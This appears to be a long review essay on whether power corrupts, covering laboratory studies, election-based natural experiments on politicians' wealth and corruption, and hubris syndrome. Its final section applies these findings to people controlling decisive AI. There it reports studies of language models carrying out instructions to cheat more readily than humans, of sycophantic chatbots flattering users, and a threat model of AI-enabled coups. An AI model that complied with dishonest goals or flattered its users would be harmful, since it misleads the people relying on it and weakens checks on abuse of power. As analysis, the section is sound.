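A promotion usually gives people more say over both others and their own working day. Aleksandra Cislak, a psychologist in Warsaw, and her colleagues suspected that only power over others does harm. In three surveys, they asked people how much power they had over others and how much control they had over their own lives. They also asked about verbal aggression, such as getting into arguments whenever people disagree, and exploitativeness, such as being willing to profit at others' expense.

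| Survey | Behaviour | Correlation with power over others | Correlation with control over one's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793 adults in Poland | Verbal aggression | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 445 employees in the United States | Exploitativeness | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| 557 employees in Poland | Verbal aggression | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 557 employees in Poland | Exploitativeness | 0.09 | −0.10 |

All these correlations are small. The contrast became clearer when the researchers compared people who had the same amount of one kind of control but different amounts of the other. In these comparisons, people with more power over others behaved worse in all three surveys, and people with more control over their own lives behaved better, although the second link was not quite statistically significant in the American sample.

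This could explain why rank often seems to make so little difference. In the last survey, exploitativeness averaged 3.01 out of 7 among ordinary employees, 3.10 among middle managers and 3.17 among top managers, scores too close to tell apart. Cislak's team argues that higher rank brings more control both over other people and over one's own work, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. If so, an organisation could give its managers more freedom over their own work without giving them more people to command.

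The surveys can't show that either kind of control caused anything. Quarrelsome people may claim more power over others, and contented people may both feel in control and argue less. An experiment also conflicts with the surveys. *Redefining power in social psychology* (Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie, 2025) notes that Wildschut and Insko's players competed more when they had more control over the other side's credits, and also when they had more control over their own. The experiment is better evidence about causes, although controlling a few credits in a game is very different from feeling in charge of one's life.

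### Power without respect

A permit official whom applicants despise has power but little status. Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky argued that this combination is dangerous because people find low status painful and power frees them to act on their feelings. In their account, power reveals a passing resentment rather than a lasting trait.

In an experiment described in Kellogg School's *Power corrupts, especially when it lacks status*, researchers told students that they would work with a fellow student on a business exercise. They randomly assigned each student either a high-status role, "idea producer", or a low-status role, "worker". The students then picked activities for their partner from a list of ten, some of them demeaning, such as barking like a dog three times. Students with high power and low status picked more demeaning activities than students with any other combination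 of power and status.

Because of random assignment, the result can't be due to bitter people ending up in unpopular jobs. The explanation also fits an earlier finding by Fast and Serena Chen that powerful people who felt incompetent were more aggressive, and that boosting their self-esteem reduced this. But the students gained nothing by humiliating their partners, so their behavior is evidence about cruelty more than corruption. The result may also not extend to kinder uses of power, since *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* found that raising people's power increased helpfulness more than raising their status did.

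The researchers suggest that a lack of respect may have contributed to American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and they compare the abuse with the Stanford prison experiment. Neither case tests the theory, because neither has a comparison group of respected guards. Galinsky recommends that workplaces make people in jobs with power but little respect feel valued. Fast adds that the chance of a promotion or a bonus for treating others well might help. But a bonus might work just as well on a widely admired boss, so its success would not confirm that disrespect was the problem.

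### Feeling responsible

Tost argues that psychologists' usual methods hide a good effect of power. When new managers feel powerful and realise that other people's pay and prospects now depend on their decisions, they should feel responsible for those people and become more attentive to their needs. But most people also associate power with being forceful and going after what they want. If a researcher gets managers to think consciously about being powerful, perhaps by asking them to write an essay about it, this association may take over, and they will act as powerful people are supposed to act.

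Tost and Johnson's experiment supports part of the argument, because people with formal power felt a sense of responsibility and people who only felt powerful did not. If this holds generally, researchers who rely on primes have missed much of the responsibility that people feel when they hold formal power.

The results of Bendahan's money games conflict with Tost's argument, because most high-power leaders took extra money even though their power was real and the instructions never drew attention to it. This may be because the followers were anonymous. If so, the sense of responsibility depends on some relationship with the people affected, and may be weakest in someone whose decisions affect millions of strangers.

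Two other papers suggest that power does not automatically make people feel responsible. *A matter of focus* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2017) found that power holders felt more responsible just after focusing on other people than after focusing on themselves. In a study of leaders and an experiment, *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* found that power holders felt more responsible than powerless people when they identified strongly with their shared group. A manager may therefore be more likely to take on the duties of the job along with its privileges if they think of the staff as "us" rather than "them".

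People also differ in where they think their power came from. Gobel, Choi and Uchida (2025), in *Entrusted power enhances psychological other-orientation and altruistic behavioural tendencies*, distinguished power people believe they earned on merit from power they believe others granted them. An elected chair of a tenants' association might think "I won" or "they chose me". In surveys and experiments across three studies with 926 people in Japan and the United States, those who saw their power as entrusted were more inclined to take other people's perspective, share their feelings and behave altruistically.

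Bettache and colleagues go further and describe people who think they earned their power as less concerned about others and more self-serving. Gobel and colleagues compare the two views of power with each other, so their comparison can't by itself show whether seeing power as earned makes people worse or seeing it as entrusted makes them better. In the surveys, the influence could also run the other way, since considerate people may be more willing to credit others for their own success. The experiments are more convincing on that point, and the agreement between two countries with different traditions of authority is encouraging.

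None of this shows that people who talk about responsibility behave responsibly. Wang, Liu and Li (2024), in *Power shapes power construal*, had 261 Americans write about having or lacking power, then asked them how powerful people use it. Those who had written about having power agreed more that powerful people use it to benefit others and pursue helpful goals (an average of 5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.46; *d* of about 0.5). The two groups did not clearly differ on whether powerful people use it selfishly. The study had no neutral group, so recalling powerlessness may have made people more cynical. But power may also give people a flattering view of what it is for, and a ruler who sincerely believes he serves the people may still rob them.

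### Entitlement

Power could lead to abuse through entitlement, the belief that one deserves more than other people, without any loss of conscience. A manager who feels owed company money does not think of taking it as theft. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who thought they had provided something essential exaggerated their contribution and felt entitled as a result. Kipnis thought managers came to take credit for their workers' output in a similar way.

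In *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism Among Individuals with High Baseline Testosterone* (2018), Nicole Mead, Roy Baumeister and colleagues measured participants' testosterone, then randomly gave some of them power. Power increased the toxic component of narcissism, which combines entitlement with a readiness to exploit others, only among people who already had high testosterone. In their data, this kind of narcissism was in turn associated with misusing power.

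The finding by Mead's team supports a mixture of two explanations. Gaining power changed people's attitudes, as the transformation explanation requires, but only some people were susceptible. The finding also agrees with Bendahan's, that power led leaders with higher testosterone to take more. However, neither study altered anyone's testosterone, so a related trait such as competitiveness could explain both results.

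Even if power makes people feel entitled, they may not abuse it. In Batruch's large survey, people of higher social class felt more entitled but were barely more willing to lie. Wang and colleagues suggest that powerful people may not notice their own entitlement, in which case questionnaires would miss some of it. Researchers could instead ask people, before and after a promotion, to divide money for the same work between themselves and others.

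### How far to trust these findings

Most of these findings are interactions, meaning that the effect of power depends on something else. Researchers need much larger samples to detect an interaction than a simple difference, because they have to compare two differences, each of which is uncertain.

Suppose power has an effect of *d* = 0.4 on selfish people, who make up half the population, and no effect on anyone else. Researchers who studied only selfish people, half of them with power, would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To have the same chance of showing that power affects selfish people more than others, they would need about 800.

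A study with only 100 participants would detect the difference between power's effects on the two groups about 17% of the time. To be statistically significant, the difference measured in the sample would have to be at least 0.78, nearly twice its true size. A journal that published only significant results would therefore overstate the difference, and most attempts to repeat those studies with similar numbers of participants would fail. The difference is easier to detect if power has opposite effects on the two groups, as Chen and DeCelles reported. If the effects were 0.4 and −0.4, a study of 100 people would detect the difference about half the time.

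Researchers can also choose from many possible moderators. If they test ten traits that make no difference, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" interaction by luck. The interaction between greed and social class that Piff's team reported did not appear when it was retested.

Ranked by how many teams have found them, whether researchers assigned power at random, and whether anyone's behaviour changed, the moderators come out roughly in this order:

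| Moderator | Main reason to believe it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing motives and values | Several teams found it, in laboratories and workplaces | Small samples, and honesty gave Bendahan's leaders little protection |
| 2. Responsibility, including power seen as entrusted | Several teams found it, some with experiments | Mostly feelings and intentions, not conduct |
| 3. Testosterone | Two experiments agree, one of them with real money | Nobody changed testosterone levels, and samples were modest |
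| 4. Lack of respect | Random assignment | Rests mainly on one experiment about demeaning tasks |
| 5. Power over others compared with control over one's own life | Nearly 1,800 people in three surveys | Tiny correlations, no random assignment, and a conflicting experiment |

The order of the lower three is debatable, and one good study could change it. To test the top-ranked moderator, researchers would have to measure people's values, wait a few weeks, and then give a random half of them real power over other people's money, while keeping the amount each person could take the same. With about 800 participants, they could find out whether power makes some people behave better or only corrupts them less.

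## Does holding public office corrupt, and does accountability prevent it?

Researchers cannot assign seats in parliament at random, but very close elections come near to doing so. When a candidate wins by a few dozen votes, a chance event such as rain on polling day could have changed the result. Narrow winners should therefore resemble narrow losers in honesty and ambition as well as in age and education. If the winners later grow richer than the losers, the likely reason is that they held office, not the kind of person who seeks it.

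### How a close election works as an experiment

Economists call the method a regression discontinuity design. They plot an outcome, such as wealth, against each candidate's vote margin, with losers to the left of zero and winners to the right. If richer candidates attract more votes, wealth would rise gradually across the graph, but that would not make it jump at zero, where a single vote can decide who takes office. Researchers draw one line through the losers and another through the winners, and the gap between the lines at zero is their estimate of the effect of holding office.

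The method fails if candidates can control whether they narrowly win or lose, for example by fraud in a tight count. Eggers and Hainmueller (2009), in *MPs for Sale?*, applied it to British politicians and tested its assumptions. Narrow winners and losers did not clearly differ in birth year, occupation or number of earlier attempts to win a seat. Wealth also did not clearly jump at margins of five or ten points, where nobody gains or loses a seat.

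Even a perfect comparison of election winners and losers rules out only selection as the explanation for a gap in wealth. Winners get opportunities that losers lack, so the gap could still come from opportunity, disclosure or transformation. The estimate also applies only to candidates in close races, who may behave better than politicians with safe seats because voters are more likely to remove them.

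### British MPs and their directorships

Eggers and Hainmueller looked up the wealth left at death by 427 Conservative and Labour politicians who had stood for Parliament between 1950 and 1970. Conservatives who narrowly won a seat left about £546,000 in 2007 prices, 83% more than the £298,000 or so left by those who narrowly lost, although the interval for that difference runs from 8% to 212%. For Labour candidates, winning made no clear difference (−18%, interval −52% to 31%).

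Company directorships are a better explanation for the Conservatives' gain than their salaries as MPs. More than three quarters of new MPs surveyed in 1979 had taken a pay cut to enter Parliament. In 1983, Conservatives who had won seats sat on an estimated average of 0.46 boards of listed companies, compared with 0.13 for those who had lost, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. By the researchers' rough calculation, directors' fees could account for much of the extra wealth.

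Parliament's rules allowed these jobs, so it is debatable whether the MPs were corrupt. In a survey from the mid-1980s, only 20% of MPs thought it corrupt for a member to take a company's money to arrange dinners and meetings for its executives at the House of Commons. The public was stricter, with more than 80% in a 1994 poll saying it was improper for MPs to accept payment for advice about parliamentary matters. If corruption means breaking a norm one would otherwise accept, many of these MPs were not corrupt. But like Rustichini and Villeval's players, they may have found it easy to approve of an arrangement that paid them.

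Winners from both parties got the same office, so whether it made them rich must have depended on something else. Eggers and Hainmueller think that trade unions explain most of the difference between the parties. Unions financed the Labour Party, sponsored more than 40% of its MPs between 1945 and 1975, and could stop sponsoring a member who displeased them. A Labour MP who sold advice to a private firm risked losing the sponsorship and then the seat. Labour members may also have disapproved of such work, or had less to offer businesses.

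### Indian politicians who declared their assets

Since late 2003, candidates in India's state elections have had to declare what they and their dependants own. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, used these declarations to compare winners with runners-up. Winners' assets grew 3–5% a year faster, and the difference also appeared in close elections.

*Essays in Finance and Economics* (Schulz, 2014), a thesis that includes an earlier version of the study, covers 570 constituencies where both the winner and the runner-up stood again at the next election and so declared their assets twice. The median winner and the median runner-up each started with about 3.8 million rupees ($76,000). About five years later, the median winner had 9.7 million and the median runner-up had 8.3 million. The typical salary of a state legislator was only 8,000 rupees ($160) a month.

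The average conceals large differences:

| Comparison | Difference in yearly asset growth |
|---|---|
| All winners and runners-up | About 3 points |
| Ministers and other winners | About 12 points |
| Ministers and re-elected former ministers who no longer held a ministry | About 6 points |
| Winners and losers at the threshold, in four states known for corruption | More than 10 points |
| Winners and losers at the threshold, in other states | No visible jump |

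Ministers earned official salaries only slightly higher than other legislators did, and they faced stricter rules on outside work. Talent is also a less likely explanation, because the former ministers used for comparison had been good enough to get the same job, and most had lost it because their party lost power.

Two elections in the state of Bihar in 2005 provided another check. The February vote produced no government, so the state voted again in October. Some candidates who ran both times won only in February, and others won only in October. All of them had shown that they could win, but only the October winners got a full term. Their advantage over the February winners was similar to the one that Schulz and his co-authors found across the four states known for corruption, which include Bihar.

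These results suggest that some politicians used office to enrich themselves, but they do not show how many did, because a few very corrupt people can raise an average while most of their colleagues stay honest. In *Corruption Among India's Politicians*, Bhavnani found that winners had a similar advantage of 4–6% a year. Only 4–9% of winners had gained more than they could have earned legitimately, however, and Bhavnani calls the results statistically fragile.

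The declarations are also incomplete, because politicians can hide bribes and researchers could follow only people who stood again. Schulz argues that this second gap makes the estimate too low, because runners-up who had lost money were more likely to drop out. The estimate would be too high if the runners-up who prospered most in business gave up politics.

Newcomers to office gained nothing from winning, and may even have lost by it, while the advantage for incumbents was more than 12% a year. This difference could mean that honest newcomers become corrupt in office, but it could also arise because newcomers have fewer contacts and less influence. Lehne (2017) found evidence of favouritism in an Indian road-building programme in which state legislators had no formal say over contracts, so informal influence probably matters a good deal.

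Chaudhary and Yuan (2021), in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, followed senior Indian civil servants from post to post. After officials moved to an important ministry, the value of their assets grew 10% faster a year. They already held high office before the move, so gaining power for the first time probably doesn't explain the change. The simplest explanation is that the new post gave them more favors to sell, although officials who wanted to make money may also have lobbied for such posts.

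### What an extra term does to a mayor

If power corrupts gradually, long-serving politicians should behave worse than new ones. Coviello and Gagliarducci tested this in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, using building work that Italian towns put out to tender between 2000 and 2005. They compared towns where the mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor narrowly lost to a newcomer. Firms competed by offering a discount on a maximum price, so a smaller discount meant a more expensive project.

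One more term in office reduced the number of bidders by about 11% and the winning discount by about 0.7 percentage points. On a typical project of €540,000, the town paid roughly €3,400 more. The share of projects that went to the most successful firm rose by nearly 6 points, from an average of 22%.

The researchers' second test used a change in the law. In March 1993, Italy limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun earlier. Mayors who first took office just before the change could therefore serve one more term than those who took office just after it. In this comparison, longer service was again associated with fewer bidders, smaller discounts and more repeat winners.

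The extra cost is well under 1% of the price, and it could be innocent if experienced mayors had learned which firms do good work and were willing to pay for it. But in towns with delivery data, each extra term added about a month to the delays. Longer-serving mayors also tended to pay more for goods and services, whose quality varies less than that of building work.

Coviello and Gagliarducci prefer an explanation in which nobody's character changes. In their model, some mayors and some firms are willing to collude from the start, but they do not know who the others are. A crooked mayor meets one firm at random in each term. If a share *q* of firms are crooked, the chance that the mayor has met at least one of them after *t* terms is:

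1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*

Suppose a dishonest mayor deals with one new firm each term, and one firm in five is crooked. The chance that the mayor has met a crooked firm is 20% after one term, 36% after two and 49% after three. The town's contracts get steadily worse, even though the mayor was just as dishonest on the first day.

The researchers also found that the longer a mayor served, the more of the town's auctions a single official tended to run. This is consistent with mayors building a network of trusted people, but also with mayors slowly losing all scruples. Moving long-serving mayors to towns where they knew nobody could help distinguish the two explanations. Mayors who had relied on connections would have to build new ones before they could collude, while those whose character had changed would be ready to collude at once.

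### Brazilian mayors with nothing left to win

Part of the main field study of accountability, conducted in Brazil, comes close to that test. Since 1997, Brazilian mayors have been able to serve two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began to pick towns by public lottery and send auditors to check how they had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audits to compare mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors who could not.

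Researchers read reports on 496 towns and added up the money lost to rigged contracts, inflated bills and theft. In the town of Itapetinga, for example, officials advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

Ferraz and Finan found that mayors in their second and last term lost about 7.4% of the audited money to corruption. Mayors who could run again lost 1.9 percentage points less, which Ferraz and Finan describe as 27% less. After they adjusted for differences between the towns and the mayors, the gap was 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 4.9.

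The lottery randomized which towns the auditors visited but not which mayors could stand again, so Ferraz and Finan also compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won or narrowly lost the previous election. The gap in this comparison was at least as large, at 2.8 to 4.7 points depending on the method, but the margins of error were wide.

Their explanation is a calculation that a dishonest mayor might make. In the first term, the mayor can take a corrupt gain *r* now and lose the next election, or behave well and win it. A second term would bring an average corrupt gain *μ* and the pleasure of office, *E*, but the mayor values future rewards at only a fraction *δ* of present ones. The mayor behaves well in the first term if:

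*r* ≤ *δ*(*μ* + *E*)

Suppose that *μ* is worth $50,000, *E* $30,000, and *δ* is 0.9. The right-hand side is then $72,000, so a mayor who could steal $60,000 will refuse in the first term but take the same sum in the second. This is disclosure, because the only change between the two terms is that the restraint has been removed.

Second-term mayors have also had four more years in power, which might have corrupted them or taught them how to steal. To check this, Ferraz and Finan looked at first-term mayors who had run a town in an earlier period and returned after a gap. Corruption was still 3.8 points lower under these mayors than under second-term mayors. If their earlier time in power had permanently corrupted them, the prospect of another election was enough to suppress the effect. But corruption may also have been lower because some of their old contacts had moved on, or because voters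 were more willing to bring back honest mayors.

A second check looked at mismanagement that voters seldom notice, such as spending health money on teachers' salaries, and the two groups of mayors hardly differed. Mayors who had become less principled in general should have done more of this too, while those who only feared the voters had reason to hold back only on what voters could see.

The gap in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors was largest in towns without local media and small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. This is unexpected, because elections should restrain mayors most where voters are well informed. Perhaps journalists and prosecutors restrain even mayors who will never face the voters again, so elections matter most where no one else is checking. Even without local media, voters can notice some signs of corruption themselves, such as an unbuilt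 classroom.

The Italian and Brazilian studies support different conclusions about term limits. A limit breaks up the connections a mayor builds over time, but it also leaves mayors in their final term with nothing to gain from pleasing voters. In the Italian comparison of close elections, mayors who could not stand again attracted more bidders and larger discounts than others who had served as long, though Coviello and Gagliarducci's other analyses did not consistently confirm this. Perhaps mayors who still need to win an election also need support from local firms.

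### Better behaviour or different people?

Accountability can reduce corruption without making anyone more honest, because it also affects who stays in office. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) found that releasing the audits before an election cut sitting mayors' chances of re-election by about 20%, and by more in towns with a radio station. *Financial disclosure and political selection* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2019) found that in India, the share of sitting politicians who left before the vote rose by 13 percentage points after the first asset declarations. Those who remained were more likely to win, which suggests that voters thought the right people had left.

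Nobody can retire or lose an election in an experiment, so accountability can work only by changing behaviour. This makes the three studies in *Leader power and self-serving behavior*, in which accountability restrained powerful leaders, useful. Telling leaders that they must explain themselves hints at what the experimenter wants, but real accountability also hints at what is expected. The hint is therefore less of a problem here than in experiments that use essays about power.

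The lead researcher, Diana Rus, concluded in an earlier doctoral thesis, *The Dark Side of Leadership* (2009), that power did not necessarily make leaders more self-serving. Rus suggested that fair procedures, perspective-taking and accountability might restrain powerful leaders who are inclined to serve themselves. An organisation can require fair procedures and accountability of everyone without first working out which leaders need them.

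### Hubris syndrome

Politicians hold large and lasting power that they competed to get, which no laboratory can reproduce. But asset declarations and audit reports record what officials did or gained. They rarely show whether office changed how those officials thought. The best-known claim that power changes how political leaders think comes from medicine.

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that holding great power, or holding power for a long time, can produce a "hubris syndrome". In The Psychologist, Owen describes it as an acquired personality change in people who have no mental illness and seemed normal before.

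Owen and Davidson listed 14 symptoms. According to Owen's HuffPost article *Creon's Fatal Flaw*, seven are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, and two correspond to other personality disorders. The other five are specific to hubris and include identifying oneself with the nation and expecting history or God to vindicate one's decisions. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including one of those five.

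They applied the list to a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, and diagnosed George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair with hubris syndrome. According to Hektoen International, Owen saw some hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought he also had bipolar disorder, and found Woodrow Wilson's history complicated by earlier anxiety and depression. Owen cleared Harry Truman, Dwight Eisenhower, Gerald Ford and Ronald Reagan.

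This work is limited because Owen and Davidson diagnosed leaders from biographies, already knowing how each leader's time in office had turned out. A biographer may call a leader resolute after a successful war and reckless after a failed one, even if the leader made both decisions in the same way. Half of the symptoms are also symptoms of narcissism, which makes people more likely to become leaders. A prime minister who ignores advice in the tenth year may have wanted to ignore it from the start but lacked the authority.

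There was also no comparison group, and the definition makes one hard to find. People can have the syndrome only if they have held substantial power and the symptoms appeared afterwards, so an arrogant surgeon or a defeated candidate who grows more grandiose with age does not count. The definition therefore assumes that power caused the change, which is what researchers need to establish.

Close elections could also help show whether office makes leaders more grandiose. Researchers could compare narrow winners with narrow losers by having raters score their speeches and letters from before and after the election, with names, dates and mentions of office removed. If grandiosity grew mainly among the winners, office would be a likely cause, although a grandiose leader is not necessarily corrupt.

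According to The Psychologist, Owen and Davidson think term limits, such as the American president's two terms, and a political climate that holds leaders to account can help prevent the syndrome. They also value a leader's ability to tolerate being laughed at. The evidence for accountability is stronger than the evidence for the syndrome itself, and voters can demand accountability without a diagnosis. Term limits are a less certain remedy, since Brazilian mayors in their last permitted term stole more than those who could run again.

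## What do the findings predict about people who control decisive AI capability?

The mayor of Itapetinga needed help to rig the school-lunch contract, and any of the helpers could have refused or talked to the auditors. A person with decisive AI capability, meaning AI strong enough to give its controller a lasting advantage that others cannot check, might not need most such helpers.

No researcher has studied anyone who controls decisive AI capability, so the findings can support only conditional predictions, some of which require extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

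### Fewer people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. These people can desert, leak, strike or quietly do nothing, and a leader who expects that has to be careful. If AI could do their work, the leader would need far fewer people's consent. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about AI systems loyal to a single leader, loyalties hidden from everyone else, and a few people having capabilities that nobody else can get.

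In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI that could replace a great many officials. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Suppose a scheme needs 50 people to go along with it, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.5%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, the chance rises to 59%. Real people watch one another, so one refusal may set off others, and seeing everyone else obey may keep doubters quiet. The leader is equally willing in both cases and only the opportunity differs, so the argument would hold even if power had no effect on anyone's character. An AI system might also refuse, but whoever controls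 its training can try to remove the refusals.

### How the position compares with the conditions studied

| Condition | Most relevant evidence | What it suggests | How far it must stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people affected | Leaders with one or three followers; students taking from 16 others | Perhaps more corruption, though a repeat found no clear effect of extra followers | Very far, from 16 people to millions |
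| Duration | Italian mayors' extra terms; graduates followed for about 14 years | Slightly more, with no sign that people became nastier in general | Far, from fixed terms to no fixed end |
| Discretion | A new option in the money games, tested by two teams; Indian ministers | More | Far in scale, but the direction is fairly consistent |
| Accountability | Brazilian mayors; leaders in laboratories | More when someone removes it | Least far, though the mayors still faced courts and auditors |
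| Dependence on others | Players who did not need their opponent's cooperation | More | Far, from one choice about credits |
| How the holder got the position | Studies of careers, dominance and psychopathic traits | Unclear | Very far, with hardly any data on the very top |

The first row extends a laboratory result to a population of 300 million. It assumes that each time the number of followers triples, the odds of a leader taking extra money rise as much as they did between one and three followers in the first experiment by Bendahan and colleagues. On that assumption, only about one leader in five million would resist taking extra money. With the figures from the repeat by Giurge and colleagues, the same calculation gives about a third, and neither number is usable as a forecast.

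The number of people affected may matter more because large numbers make individuals anonymous, which could weaken the sense of responsibility that Tost and Johnson describe. Someone whose decisions affect a whole country may know most of its people only as statistics.

The Italian result on duration may understate the risk from a leader whose AI does whatever it is told. In the model that Coviello and Gagliarducci prefer, a dishonest mayor is slow to do harm only because finding a crooked firm takes years. A leader with such an AI wouldn't need to search for one, so harm that took the mayor three terms to arrange could happen in the first month.

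The evidence on accountability needs the least extrapolation to apply to people who control decisive AI capability. Even so, Brazilian mayors in their last term still had to worry about prosecutors, journalists and federal auditors, whereas decisive AI capability might weaken several checks at once. This is a reason to expect a larger effect than the one in Brazil, but nobody has measured what happens when every check is removed.

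It is harder to predict how rulers would behave if they no longer needed people's labour or taxes. They would resemble the players in Wildschut and Insko's game who did not need the other side's cooperation, and who competed much more often than equals did. But those players were students making a single choice, so the result may not hold for a ruler who lives among the same people for years.

### Giving dishonest orders to a machine

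Obedient helpers may also affect what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies that tested this with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more if the reported number was higher. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others told a machine how to report them by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

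According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, about 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, and about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine. When they only had to set a goal, 12–16% were honest.

Someone who turns a dial to "profit" never has to tell the machine to lie. In the model that Bendahan and colleagues use, this would make breaking the norm psychologically easier, even if the person had no more power. A less worrying explanation is that some participants may have taken the dial as permission, since the researchers had put it there. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the work, reports that the effect appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to, so dishonest people's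 preference for delegating can't fully explain it.

Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to human agents and to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to. The main difference was that the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not stop it.

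The participants were ordinary people playing for small sums, and powerful people may respond differently. Executives already give vague goals to human staff ("hit the number, I don't care how"), so an AI may offer them little extra moral distance. The compliance result applies better to powerful people, because it concerns the agent rather than the person giving the orders. Newer models may refuse more often than the ones in these experiments. But someone has to write the prohibitions, and a person with full control of the system could leave them out.

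### Advisers that flatter

An AI that does a leader's work could also advise the leader. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examines sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to take the user's side. In its live experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that flattered them or did not.

After the flattering conversations, people were 1.06 points more certain on a seven-point scale that they had been in the right (interval 0.81 to 1.30), and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.25 to 0.78). They also thought the flattering chatbot gave better answers, trusted its moral judgement more, and were more eager to use it again. These figures are adjusted for differences in personality and attitudes to AI.

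*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from three experiments with 3,285 people. Short political conversations with flattering chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain. The conversations also strengthened participants' belief that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Yet participants considered the flattering chatbots unbiased.

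None of this work tested powerful people or measured abuse. The conflict experiment compared a flattering chatbot with one that did not flatter, so part of the difference may come from the second chatbot making people more apologetic. The effect of a single conversation is also weak evidence about the effect of years of advice.

Powerful people have always had flatterers, and a president who hears praise all day may hardly notice more of it from a chatbot. But people seem to take a chatbot's praise as a neutral opinion, whereas a courtier's motives are obvious. A human adviser can also resign in disgust or gossip about the leader, which Keltner and Van Kleef regard as one way subordinates keep leaders in check. And if leaders are as keen as other people to return to a chatbot that agrees with them, those who control an AI could end up with a flatterer by asking for adjustments until they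 liked its advice.

### Reasons to expect better behaviour

The people most likely to control decisive AI are already rich or in high office. An extra $8 in a laboratory game or a mayor's cut of a building contract would not tempt a billionaire. Large replications have also given little support to the claim that rich people behave worse. So it would be a mistake to predict that they will start stealing as Indian ministers or Brazilian mayors did.

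But money is only one temptation. A leader might also want to stay in charge, silence critics, or impose a plan for the world that seems obviously right. A rich leader could still do any of these things, and experiments in which people can only take money give no reassurance about such abuses.

Selection might favour conscientious people, because boards, investors and skilled staff can refuse to back someone they distrust. In Anderson's study, selfish and quarrelsome graduates gained no advantage in their careers. Leaders chosen by others may also see their power as entrusted to them, a view that Gobel and colleagues linked to more concern for other people.

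This helps less if someone gets unchecked control by breaking rules. Suppose 5% of the possible holders would be willing to seize such control, and that this willingness makes them ten times as likely as the others to end up with it. They would then make up about 34% of the people who hold it, even if power changed no one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the last step to control could favor less decent people even if ordinary careers reward decency.

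The most serious objection, which is largely right, is that small average effects among students and employees may not predict anything about a handful of very unusual people. Wei and Jiao's estimate for harmful behaviour is little help in predicting what a particular leader will do, and unchecked power could have a larger effect, no effect or the opposite effect.

A small average effect can still matter if the behaviour in question is rare and disastrous. Suppose the tendency to abuse power follows a bell curve, and 1% of people are far enough along it to commit some grave abuse. If power moved everyone 0.3 standard deviations toward abuse, that share would rise to about 2.1%, more than doubling the risk even though most people would behave as before. Nobody knows whether the curve has that shape at its extreme end.

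### Five conditional predictions

Of the predictions in this section, the weakest support is for the common one that people with enormous power will lose the ability to understand other people's perspectives. The best-known result behind it failed to replicate, and other studies suggest that powerful people lack the motive more than the ability. AI might even make a leader better informed about what people feel, by analysing what they write, but the leader could still ignore an accurate report of public misery.

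The case that removing accountability does harm is much stronger. It rests on studies of officials handling public money as well as on experiments in which nobody could leave office, and it holds even if nobody's personality changes.

| If … | then … | Supporting evidence | Strength | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody can remove or punish the holder | self-serving use of power will increase | Brazilian mayors; Rus's experiments on accountable leaders; Labour MPs who depended on unions | Moderate, and the strongest of the five | Officials who lose several checks at once behave no worse than those who keep them |
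| AI gives the holder new ways to take what they want | more holders will take it than would today | The added option in the games of Bendahan and colleagues and of Giurge and colleagues; Indian ministers | Moderate for direction, weak for size | People who are already rich or senior ignore added options, even ones that offer something they want |
| the holder can give AI broad goals instead of explicit orders | more dishonest acts will happen, with fewer refusals | Köbis and colleagues | Moderate for ordinary people, weak for leaders | AI systems reliably refuse their own controllers, or human staff prove just as compliant |
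| the holder relies on AI advisers that flatter | the holder will be surer of being right and slower to make amends | Experiments on sycophantic chatbots | Weak for leaders, since no one has tested them | Experienced leaders discount the praise or choose advisers that contradict them |
| someone holds such power for long | they will become worse at understanding other people | Galinsky's 2006 experiments; some results from live conversations | Weak | People given lasting power at random read others as accurately as before when they have a reason to try |

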